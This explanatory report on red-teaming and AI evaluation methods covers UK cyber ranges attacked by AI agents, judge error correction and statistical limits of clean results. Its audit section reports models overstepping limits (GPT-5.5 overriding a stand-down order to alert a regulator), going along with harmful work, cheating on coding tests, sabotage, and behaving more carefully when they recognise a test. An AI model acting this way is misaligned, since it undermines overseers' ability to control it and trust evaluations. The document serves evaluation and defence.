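Results improved within weeks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the range in 2 of 10 attempts, a figure AISI later gave as 3 of 10. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the best result had reached 6 of 10 by May. The model with that result also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

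The Last Ones has no active defenders and few defensive tools, and an agent isn't penalised for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but it couldn't tell from the test how the model would perform against well-defended ones. AISI planned harder ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response.

### Zero Energy

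Zero Energy, a test range whose results AISI published in December 2026, is a partial answer. AISI built it over five months with the security company SpecterOps and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range simulates a company doing sensitive research. It has encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators, and endpoint protection, which is software that looks for attacks on individual machines. The goal was to gain control of the research network by recovering its administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. The range was built without a planted route to that goal. NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

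| Model | Completed runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run with GPT-6 Astra (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Engadget).

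Besides the disabled safeguards, several conditions favoured the models. Help Net Security reports that AISI had turned off a Windows feature protecting stored credentials, for technical reasons, and that the software updates predated September 2026. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into first. However, AISI thinks a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results, and NCSC's Peter Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*).

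Zero Energy had no security staff and no incident response, by people or by AI. Its endpoint protection could block some actions automatically, but nobody investigated alerts, disconnected machines or changed passwords. The range therefore measured attack capability against fixed defences. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Haigh as saying that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team.

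The run times still give a rough idea of how long such a team would have. If an attack began at 18:00 on a Friday and took the median time of 15.4 hours, it would finish at 9:24 on Saturday. At the speed of the fastest run, it would finish at 23:18 on Friday. A company whose security staff work only on weekdays would find the alerts on Monday. According to Diario TI, Haigh thinks attacks like these would be detectable, but that detection helps only if defenders react in time.

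### Adding defenders to the range

These times could change a great deal if defenders were actively responding. An agent that loses access whenever its activity is too noticeable might move more slowly to avoid detection, or hurry to finish before anyone responds. The existing runs don't show how often agents would succeed against an active team, because the agents in those runs had no reason to hide.

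Unlike Zero Energy, some exercises include human defenders. Route Fifty's *How cyber ranges can help build trust in AI* (2026) describes Ohio Cyber Guardian 2026, a four-day event in which the Ohio National Guard, state agencies and private companies practised defending against simulated attacks. Such an event gives participants practice in working together, but it isn't evidence about autonomous AI attackers.

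A test that combined the two would run the same agent on the same range with and without a security team, and the difference in results would show what the team contributed. The testers would record how long the team took to notice the attack and how long it took to stop it, and whether the agent had reached its goal by then. Staffing should match real shifts, including nights, because a team assembled for an exercise is more alert than a lone analyst on a night shift.

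The range also needs harmless activity that looks suspicious, such as an administrator working late to install an urgent update. A team that disconnects every unusual machine would stop the attacker but also the company's business. The same risk limits automated defence. NCSC advises organisations to automate the lowest-risk actions first, which often means advising a human and leaving the system alone, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. An automatic shutdown would be much faster than an analyst, but testers should count every server it wrongly takes offline.

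Staff time is now the expensive part of such a test. Ten median runs with GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $1,700, while keeping three analysts on duty throughout would take around 460 hours of their time. A cheaper first step is to record an attack and replay its alerts to a security team at realistic speed, mixed with alerts from an ordinary day. This can show whether the team would have noticed the attack before it reached its goal, but not whether they would have stopped the attacker, because the recording can't react to what they do.

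## Checking the scenarios and the scoring

A failure in a test log can come from a weakness in the target or from a fault in the test. For example, a misconfigured router made the attack on AISI's Zero Energy range easier, and some adversaries succeed by cheating. Before the bank repairs anything, it should replay the failed scenario and ask someone who didn't write it to confirm from the record that the harm would have happened. It should also check some passes, because a faulty scenario or a lenient judge can hide a weakness, and people rarely investigate a good result.

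Suppose a language model handles the first part of each payment call, and a generator has written 600 scenarios to test it. The scenarios, the generator or the judge can be faulty.

### Impossible, mislabelled and repeated scenarios

An impossible scenario has no correct response. If a genuine request requires a callback but the invented customer record has no phone number, the target must either break the procedure or turn away a real customer. When every version of the target fails a scenario, however different the versions are, the scenario may be impossible or only very hard. A specialist has to try completing it by hand to find out which.

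A scenario is mislabelled when the response marked as correct is wrong. For example, the generator might label a payment as fraud even though the bank's rules allow it. If the target's supposed mistake looks sensible to a specialist, that is a sign the scenario is mislabelled.

Two fraud specialists can check a random sample of 60 scenarios. Each decides separately, without seeing the label or the target's reply, whether the situation could happen at this bank and what the right response would be. If 3 of the 60 are faulty, the best estimate for the whole set is 5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 14 percent. Even if they find none, the true share could be almost 5 percent.

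The specialists should also read every scenario that the target failed. If the target failed 30 scenarios and 20 of those were faulty, two thirds of the reported failures would be false. A random sample of 60 would contain only about two of the 20, because they make up just 3 percent of the set.

Specialists also disagree with each other. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts labelled 270 replies from language models as safe or unsafe, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.69. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement. If both experts had called half the replies unsafe, that kappa would mean they agreed on about 85 percent. The bank should have its specialists discuss the cases they disagree on, and remove any scenario they still can't settle.

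Near-copies show up as failures that cluster around one story. To measure diversity, the bank can sort the scenarios by story, such as an accident abroad or a new supplier, and calculate

effective number of stories = 1 / Σ *p*ᵢ²

where *p*ᵢ is the share of scenarios that use story *i*. Five stories with 120 scenarios each give 5. If the five have 360, 120, 60, 30 and 30 scenarios, the result is 2.4, so the set is about as varied as one with two or three equally common stories. A target that failed only the largest group would have a failure rate of 60 percent, although it had a problem with one story out of five. The bank should therefore report failures by story as well as overall. The measure depends on how finely people divide the stories, so comparisons between sets need the same categories.

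### Scenarios that look like tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave more carefully than it would in use, which would make it look safer than it is.

The most direct sign that a model has recognised a test is that it writes in its reasoning that the situation looks like one. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier audits in which some models did this 17 to 21 percent of the time. This is a lower bound on how often they recognised a test, since a model can do so without writing it down.

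A second measure is the realism win rate. A model sees a test transcript beside a transcript of real use and has to decide which is real. The win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the test as the real one, so 50 percent would mean it can't tell them apart. This measure comes closer to an upper bound on awareness, because a model that spots the test in a direct comparison might suspect nothing if it saw the test alone.

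Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) used this measure on 50 Petri audits in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*. In each audit, the target had to fix software that could not pass its tests, with instructions not to change the tests. The win rate was 4.6 percent when the auditor had to invent the system prompt, tools and code, and 32.8 percent when it had real ones to copy or adapt.

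Some clues that reveal a test are part of the scenario itself. In work on Petri 2.0, Anthropic distinguished clues in the environment, such as inconsistent tool results, from clues in the task, such as giving the model unusual authority. Testers can remove environment clues, but removing task clues may also remove what they want to test. Anthropic edited the seed instructions and added a classifier that flags implausible messages for the auditor to rewrite. Together, these changes reduced Claude models' stated awareness of being tested by a median of 47 percent.

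Ahlqvist and colleagues went further with a method they call critique refinement. The auditor drafts four versions of its next message. A copy of the target criticises each draft, the auditor revises it, and the copy chooses the more realistic version. After two rounds, a knockout between the four remaining versions decides which one goes to the target. The table shows the effect on the realism win rate and a judge's score for concerning behaviour.

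| Target | Win rate, ordinary Petri | Win rate, critique refinement | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

All four models could still usually pick out the test. Dish, an add-on that runs a model inside the software it's deployed in, also helped, but not enough. In coding scenarios, it raised the win rate from 9 to 21 percent for Sonnet 4.6, while the other four models stayed at 3 percent or below. It didn't reduce the models' stated awareness of being tested.

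The win rate also depends on the real transcripts used for comparison. Kissane and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to mistake real conversations for tests when the conversations involved harmful requests. A generated fraud call would therefore lose to an ordinary balance enquiry partly because of its subject. The bank should compare generated calls with real calls that aroused suspicion.

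The evidence on whether realism changes behaviour is mixed. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated on the coding tasks. In the audits by Ahlqvist and colleagues, concerning behaviour rose for three models but fell for GPT-5.5. Two examples from their transcripts may explain the difference. In one ordinary audit, GPT-5.5 monitored emissions at a power station and found falsified reports. A director ordered it to stand down, but it overrode the order and alerted the regulator. In the realistic version, nobody gave such an order and a manager was available, so it raised one authorised alert and left the rest to management. Concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, which refused openly harmful requests but often went along with them when they were part of routine work. When a law partner brushed aside its objection, it drafted legal claims that it had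 just called unsound.

More realistic audits were also longer and less confrontational, so evaluation awareness may not be the only cause of a change in behaviour. An artificial scenario can make a target look safer because the target recognises the test, or less safe because the scenario provokes more misbehaviour than real use would. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite a study of Google's Gemini agents in which measured sabotage fell to nearly zero as the environment became more realistic and the scenarios did less to encourage misbehaviour.

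Making a scenario subtler can also mean that the target is never tested. Anthropic found that some targets missed opportunities to misbehave when these came later and among more ordinary material. With critique refinement, the share of GPT-5.5 audits that ran to the turn limit rose from 18 to 72 percent, and a few never reached the situation they were meant to test. If the bank's model never had a chance to release the payment in a transcript, the bank should count the scenario as untested.

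### A generator that refuses, holds back or shares a blind spot

Outright refusals, like those Dreadnode saw, leave gaps in the log. A generator can also write a milder scenario than the one requested, which shows when a specialist can't tell which harm the scenario was meant to test. A generator that holds back is harder to notice, because few failures could mean either weak attacks or a strong target.

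Replacing one model at a time can help find the cause of a problem. When Ahlqvist and colleagues used critique refinement on GPT-5.5, the audits drifted away from their instructions. GPT-5.5 was the target, the critic and the model that chose between drafts, so they put Opus 4.8 into each role in turn. The drift stopped only when Opus 4.8 was the critic. About 9 percent of GPT-5.5's critiques took the scenario's purpose into account, compared with 49 percent of Opus 4.8's. The comparison used only ten scenarios, but the critiques support the explanation that the critic caused the drift. According to Anthropic, version 3 of Petri separates the auditor from the target so that testers can change each independently.

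The bank can run a second generator, from a different developer, with the same instructions and number of attempts. If the second generator finds failures in a category where the first found none, the first missed them because of its own limits. If neither finds any, both may have missed the same failures, since developers train models on much of the same text.

There is evidence that model judges share errors, and generators may too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four model judges with human labels. On replies that the other three had all judged wrongly, one judge's accuracy fell from 54 to 17 percent and another's from 59 to 30 percent. If their errors had been independent, accuracy would have stayed about the same. At least two of the four were built on Meta's Llama models, so models with different names may still make the same mistakes.

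Planted faults show what a generator misses. The bank in this invented example adds faults to an isolated copy of the target and measures each fault's difficulty by how many of ten human testers find it in a day. At least eight testers found each easy fault, four to seven found each medium one, and one to three found each hard one.

| Difficulty | Planted | Found by generator A | Found by generator B | Found by neither |
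|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Medium | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Hard | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

People found all twelve faults, including the four that both generators missed, so the generators share blind spots. If these generators find nothing in the real target, the bank has good evidence that the target has no easy weaknesses of these kinds, but very little evidence about hard ones.

A generator that misses easy faults may not be using its full ability. To check, the bank can plant the same fault where little is at stake, for example in a system that releases loyalty points instead of money. If the generator finds the fault there, it has the necessary skill, and something about the payment scenario is stopping it from using that skill.

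Older models with known faults can serve a similar purpose. Anthropic sometimes tries draft scenarios on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehaves more readily than newer models. If even that model does nothing wrong, the scenario may not offer a real opportunity to misbehave.

### How often model judges are wrong

A fixed rule can detect whether money left an account, but the bank needs a person or a model to judge whether the target gave away too much information or let a caller talk it into skipping a security check. The judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures it catches, and its specificity is the share of real passes it marks as passes.

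Measured agreement between model judges and people varies widely. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), the judge Llama Guard 3 agreed with two human raters on 92 of 97 replies, or 94.8 percent. All five errors overstated the attacker's success. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reports 86.7 percent agreement between its judge and human experts, with most of the errors being missed failures. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which also tested Llama Guard 3, found that three of its four judges were 51 to 59 percent accurate, when guessing would score about 50 percent.

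Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used 6,642 human labels, all for replies to adversarial attacks. A first judge had already marked these replies as harmful, which left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the replies harmful, or about 22 percent, although it swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.

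The low accuracies are therefore a poor guide to how a judge performs on ordinary conversations, but they matter a great deal when counting an adversary's successes. An adversary that makes thousands of attempts and keeps whatever the judge flags will also keep the attempts flagged by mistake. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction for false alarms.

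Adding judges has limited benefit because they can make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes types of request on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Having each judge score one quality at a time may be more useful. When Ahlqvist and colleagues compared judges with human labels on 65 transcripts, a judge that scored one quality per call matched the labels better than one that scored every quality at once. If a judge refused to score a transcript, the researchers dropped that scenario for every method under comparison, which keeps the comparison fair.

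### Scoring the request before the reply

A judge who sees the request and the reply together can let one affect how they read the other. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how graders at the company Scale AI avoid this by scoring the request before they see the reply, because a harmless reply makes the request look innocent and a dangerous one makes it look malicious. They then score how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply.

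The two scores together determine how severe a finding is. Producing working scanning software is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a victim. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure. Graders score the whole conversation, since several harmless-looking answers can add up to a working attack tool.

This method would also reveal harmless requests labelled as harmful in a test set, which Chouldechova and colleagues found in a published set. The reasoning is sound, but Oathout and colleagues are describing their own company's service and don't report whether separate scoring makes graders more accurate. The bank could find out by having two groups of specialists score the same calls, one in two steps and the other in one, and comparing how often the members of each group agree.

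### Correcting the failure rate

If the bank knows how often its judge is wrong, it can correct the overall failure rate without knowing which verdicts are wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The observed rate is the share of scenarios that the judge marks as failures. It includes the real failures that the judge catches and the passes that it wrongly flags:

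observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction. If the judge marks 10 percent of scenarios as failures and has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent, the estimated true rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.85, or 5.9 percent. The judge then flags 60 of the bank's 600 scenarios. About 35 of the 600 are real failures, of which the judge catches 32, and the other 28 flags are false alarms.

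*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, which multiplies the observed rate by the share of flags that are right. Here that gives 5.3 percent, because it removes the false alarms but doesn't add back the three failures the judge missed.

To estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, people have to label a separate set of replies, including some that the judge passed. The size of this set limits the precision of the result. With 100 real failures and 100 real passes, the confidence interval that Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend would run from 0 to about 11 percent. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, because when failures are rare, a small error in the false alarm rate affects hundreds of passes. Labelling 400 passes instead of 100 would narrow the interval to about 2 to 10 percent.

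### When the correction breaks down

The formula fails if sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the judge then flags passes as often as failures and the formula divides by zero. When the sum is just above 1, small errors in the observed rate cause large errors in the estimate. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from NUS AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, reports that 14 models recognised valid feedback more than 96 percent of the time but caught invalid feedback less than 25 percent of the time. Rates of 96 and 25 percent give a denominator of 0.21, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate moves the estimate by almost five points. The judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* are worse. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, an accuracy of 51 percent gives a denominator of 0.02, and the same one-point error moves the estimate by 50 points.

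The estimate can also be negative, which is impossible for a true rate. If the example judge flagged only 3 percent of scenarios, the estimate would be −2.4 percent. This can happen by chance when the true rate is close to zero, or because the judge raises fewer false alarms on these scenarios than on the labelled set. The bank should report the estimate as zero and give the upper end of the confidence interval.

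A more common problem is that a judge's error rates change with the material. The formula still works if failures are more or less common in the new test than in the labelled set, but not if the judge's sensitivity or specificity has changed. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge was 45 percent accurate on one model's replies to direct requests and 58 percent accurate on another's. The bank therefore has to label new replies for each kind of attack and each major version of the target. Otherwise, a new version might appear safer only because its style of reply makes the judge miss more failures.

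Published error rates need checking before anyone puts them into the formula. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* gives a false positive rate of 3.7 percent and a false negative rate of 9.6 percent, but it gets these by dividing 10 false positives and 26 false negatives by all 270 replies. The paper's other figures imply about 195 harmful replies and 75 harmless ones, so the judge got about 13 percent of each group wrong. If the judge flagged 17 percent of the replies in a new test, the formula would give a corrected figure of 15 percent with the published rates and 5 percent with the right ones.

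The paper also treats its attack success rates as lower bounds because the judge missed harmful replies more often than it flagged harmless ones. With these error rates, that holds only if more than half the replies are harmful. If fewer are harmful, false alarms outnumber misses and the measured success rate is too high.

The formula applies to single verdicts, so it doesn't work for a rate that counts a success if the judge flags any of several attempts. If the judge's specificity is 95 percent, a target that never fails still has about a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95^20) of at least one flag in 20 independent attempts. For an adversary's results, the bank should have a person read the flagged attempts for each goal until they confirm a real failure or have read them all.

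## What a result does and does not establish

Once the bank has removed faulty scenarios and corrected for its judge's errors, a single confirmed failure proves that the target can fail, which Chouldechova and colleagues call an existence proof. A test without failures proves less, because it only sets an upper limit on how often the target fails against attacks like those in the test.

### How much a clean result proves

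If every trial has the same probability *p* of failure and the trials are independent, the chance that *n* trials all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A high failure rate makes a clean result unlikely, so testers look for the rate at which it would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a control stops all 20 impostors in a test, the upper limit on the share it lets through is 13.9 percent at 95 percent confidence. HSBC's roughly 20 unsuccessful deepfake attempts therefore don't rule out controls that let through one impostor in eight. For larger tests with no failures, 3 divided by the number of attempts gives nearly the same limit.

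| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 149 | 2.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The 95 percent describes the method, which sets the limit too low in at most 5 percent of tests. It isn't the probability that this particular target is below the limit.

The bank passes its payment test only if none of the 40 volunteers loses money, but even then the true loss rate could, at 95 percent confidence, be as high as 7.2 percent. Showing that the rate is below the 2 percent pass mark would take 149 volunteers without a loss. The account-opening test has 200 volunteers and allows up to ten failures, but the bank would need four or fewer to show with the same confidence that the true failure rate is below 5 percent. The bank should therefore report whether the sample met the pass mark and, separately, which failure rates the sample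 rules out.

Sampling alone is impractical for establishing very low failure rates. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure. It suggests proving mathematically that a program is safe for most inputs and sampling only the rest. If the unproven inputs make up a millionth of the total, they can fail up to once in a thousand runs without pushing the overall rate above one in a billion, and about 3,000 clean runs on those inputs are enough to show that. Nobody can prove mathematically that an employee will make a required callback, but the bank can design its payment software to block any large payment without a logged callback. It then has to test whether the block works and how good the callbacks are, but not how often employees forget to call.

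*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures the value of a clean result by comparing how likely it is under two possible failure rates. A target is about 14 times as likely to pass all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, if its true failure rate is 0.5 percent as if it is 1 percent. But it is only 1.3 times as likely to pass them all at 0.05 percent as at 0.1 percent. A clean result is therefore good evidence that failures are not common, but it provides almost no evidence about rare ones.

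Kaur also argues that a clean result can outweigh a single observed failure. This holds when choosing between failure rates of 0.5 and 1 percent, but one failure in 520 also favours the lower rate, since the higher rate would produce about five. If the bank wants to know whether an impostor can get in at all, one confirmed case is still enough to show that one can.

### When the trials aren't independent

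The formula overstates the evidence if the trials resemble one another. A generator that writes 25 versions of a story about a customer stranded abroad hasn't produced 25 independent tests, because a target that handles one version well will probably handle the others well too. The usual correction divides the number of trials by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of versions per story, and *ρ* is the correlation between their results, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones.

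Suppose the bank's 600 scenarios consist of 24 stories with 25 versions each. If the correlation between versions of the same story is only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4 and the 600 scenarios provide as much information as about 176 independent ones. The upper limit on the failure rate after a test without failures then rises from 0.5 to roughly 1.7 percent. If the versions of each story always pass or fail together, the bank effectively has only 24 trials and the limit is 11.7 percent. Kaur warns that putting the reduced number into the formula gives only an approximation. A test without failures also has no variation from which to estimate the correlation, but the bank can estimate it from an older version of the target that failed some of the scenarios.

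The same problem affects the payment calls. If ten employees take all 80 calls, and each either always or never calls back, the bank has only ten independent trials. Ten clean trials leave an upper limit of 26 percent. The bank should spread the calls over as many employees as it can.

Reports often leave the unit of analysis unclear. Kaur cites Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2, which reported harmful output for 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so the figure is the share of prompts that produced harmful output. Users receive individual responses, but readers can't calculate the rate per response from the published numbers.

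An adversary's attempts are even less independent, because each one builds on the last. Kaur counts an expert's hundred connected attempts as one trial. By the formula, one clean trial leaves an upper limit of 95 percent. To get a second trial, the bank has to start again with a different tester or random seed, and the new tester must not know what the first one learned.

A single campaign can still be good evidence if its outcome depends strongly on whether the target is weak. Suppose a week-long campaign gets into 90 percent of seriously flawed systems and 10 percent of acceptable ones. It fails nine times as often against acceptable systems as against flawed ones, so a failed campaign is strong evidence in the bank's favour. If the campaign instead gets into 85 percent of acceptable systems, it fails only 1.5 times as often against them, and a failed campaign is much weaker evidence. An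 attack success rate on weak targets, such as copies with planted faults, measures only how often the campaign gets into flawed systems, not how often it gets into acceptable ones.

### What persistence does to a small risk

An attack that works 1 percent of the time is much more likely to succeed if the attacker can repeat it. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which is about 10 percent for ten attempts and 63 percent for a hundred. The bank's limits of two calls and three selfie videos per victim are therefore part of its defence. If the app stopped enforcing the limit on selfie videos, the measured failure rate would no longer apply.

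When an attack has several steps, the risk also depends on how much progress the attacker keeps after a failure. Suppose an impostor must complete four steps in order, each with a 5 percent chance of success, and has 40 attempts in total, each at one step. If every failure sends the impostor back to the beginning, the chance of finishing is about 0.02 percent. If the impostor keeps all progress, it is about 14 percent. Fraud is usually closer to the case where progress is kept, because a caller who learns a customer's security answers in one call still has them in the next.

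In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a test that starts an AI agent ten times at each of four steps, with the agent failing every time. They calculate how many attempts this result can cover while still showing, with 97.5 percent confidence, that the agent's probability of completing the task is at most 1 percent. The result covers a campaign of at least 169 attempts if failure erases all progress, but only ten if the agent keeps its progress.

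The number of tests needed also grows faster with the attacker's number of attempts if failures don't erase progress. When an attack has four steps and successes are rare, testing against an attacker with 16 times as many attempts takes about twice as many tests if failures erase progress, but 16 times as many if they don't. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume that the agent never does better in a real campaign than it did from the prepared starting points, but the test doesn't check this. The assumption fails if the attacker learns from earlier attempts or finds a route that skips a step.

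### Comparing success rates

Success rates measured with different numbers of attempts can't be compared, as the two jailbreaks showed. The comparison can even make the weaker of two targets look safer. Suppose each attempt on target X has a 1 percent chance of success and testers make 100 attempts per goal. They reach about 63 percent of their goals. On target Y, each attempt has a 5 percent chance, but testers make only ten per goal and reach about 40 percent. Y looks safer, although each attempt on it is five times as likely to succeed.

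The formula converts correctly between the single-attempt and repeated-attempt rates only if all the requests are equally difficult. For example, two targets could each fail on 1 percent of single attempts, but the first has a 1 percent chance of failing on each attempt at any request, while the second always fails on one request in a hundred and never on the rest. After 100 attempts per request, the attacker succeeds on 63 percent of requests against the first target and 1 percent against the second.

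Chouldechova and colleagues found this pattern when they sent 100 harmful requests to two versions of Meta's Llama 2. They sent each request 49 times under each of 49 settings, which controlled how random the replies were. The success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20 percent except at the most random settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once rose as the replies became more random. More randomness gave a small chance of success to many requests that had almost none before, and with repeated attempts these requests succeeded at least once.

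Chouldechova and colleagues also checked whether elaborate jailbreaks do better than repeating the plain request. An earlier study had compared 17 methods, using about 50 attempts per request. The best reached a success rate of 88 percent on one Llama 2 model, whose published rate for a single plain request was 31 percent. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the plain requests 50 times at a highly random setting, they reached 83 percent. They used a different judge from the earlier study, so the 5-point gap isn't reliable, but a new attack has to do better than repetition before anyone can credit its design.

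They argue that a valid comparison of two success rates must meet two conditions. The rates must describe the same kind of quantity, just as a doctor wouldn't compare two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. Each rate must also measure that quantity accurately, which depends on the choice of requests and on the judge. A larger sample doesn't help if either condition is unmet. The workshop version, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (Chouldechova and colleagues, 2024), went further and advised that success rates generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems.

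The later position is more useful to a bank, which has to choose between suppliers. The bank can put both detectors through the same test, but it can compare its own result with a figure from a supplier's brochure only if both used the same victims, generators and number of attempts. Reporting the share of victims lost after one, two and three attempts would make later comparisons easier.

### From generated cases to real frequencies

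A generator writes the cases that its instructions and training make likely, while criminals choose theirs for other reasons, so the failure rate on a generated set is not the rate the bank will see. Kaur shows that even a perfect result doesn't help without some link between the two rates. For example, a target may fail on only one kind of attack, which is rare in the test but makes up nearly all of what real attackers use.

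Kaur also compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This doesn't prove that the test prompts are unlike real attacks, since most people who use a chatbot aren't attacking it. Checking that would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

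If the bank can estimate how common each kind of attack is, it can weight the results accordingly. Importance sampling deliberately tests rare but dangerous cases more often than they occur, then gives each result a weight to undo the distortion:

weight = share of such cases in reality / share of such cases in the test

Suppose the bank estimates from its records that 90 percent of impostors use only a cloned voice, 9 percent also send a forged email, and 1 percent stage a fake video meeting. The bank runs 100 trials of each kind of attack.

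| Attack | Share in reality | Share in the test | Weight | Failures in 100 trials | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice only | 90% | 33.3% | 2.7 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Voice and email | 9% | 33.3% | 0.27 | 10 | 2.7 |
| Video meeting | 1% | 33.3% | 0.03 | 40 | 1.2 |
| All | 100% | 100% | | 51 of 300 | 6.6 of 300 |

The raw failure rate is 17 percent, and the weighted rate is 2.2 percent. A sample of 300 in natural proportions would have contained about three video meetings, too few to learn much about them.

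The weighted figure is fragile because much of it rests on a single voice-only failure. Three such failures would raise it to 4 percent. The figure also assumes that criminals will use the same mix of attacks as before. If 20 percent used video meetings, 70 percent used voice alone and 10 percent sent emails, the rate would be 9.7 percent. Criminals have a reason to switch to video meetings, because those work best. The bank should therefore publish the rate for each kind of attack and recalculate the total for several plausible mixes. Weighting cannot correct for kinds of attack that the test left out.

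The method is more reliable when the probabilities are known, as they are for a language model's output. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) measures how often a model gives a harmful reply to one request. It creates an unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful replies more often, then weights each reply by how likely the original model is to write it. With 500 samples, it can estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful reply about 95 percent of the time. The estimate covers only the chosen request, so the bank would still need to know which requests its customers and attackers make.

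### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Ordinary sampling with n samples gives almost no information about events much rarer than 1 in n, because the result is nearly always zero whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰ (*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, 2024). In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a small test by measuring how close each query came to causing a failure.

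The method estimates the probability that each query produces the harmful behaviour, either from the model's output probabilities or by sampling many replies. Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and these probabilities grow predictably as the number of queries increases. If *Q*(*n*) is the probability exceeded by only one query in *n*, then −ln *Q*(*n*) falls by roughly the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold.

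Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has a failure probability above 0.03 percent, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1.8 percent. The values of −ln *Q* are about 8 and 4, so the value halves with each tenfold increase in rarity. If that pattern continues, the value is 2 for one query in 10,000 and 1 for one in 100,000, or failure probabilities of 14 and 37 percent. A model that probably produced no harmful reply in the test would therefore be likely, in wide use, to face at least one query that often elicits one. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest values in the test.

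They tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information and on questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value for 86 percent of the misuse cases. Across all the sample sizes they tried for misuse, the forecast was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical model. In most of these tests, they forecast the probability of one exact harmful text, which is quick to compute but misses other wordings. In a smaller test, they counted any reply that contained a key piece of information, and correctly predicted 75 percent of the time whether the riskiest query would succeed in more than half its attempts.

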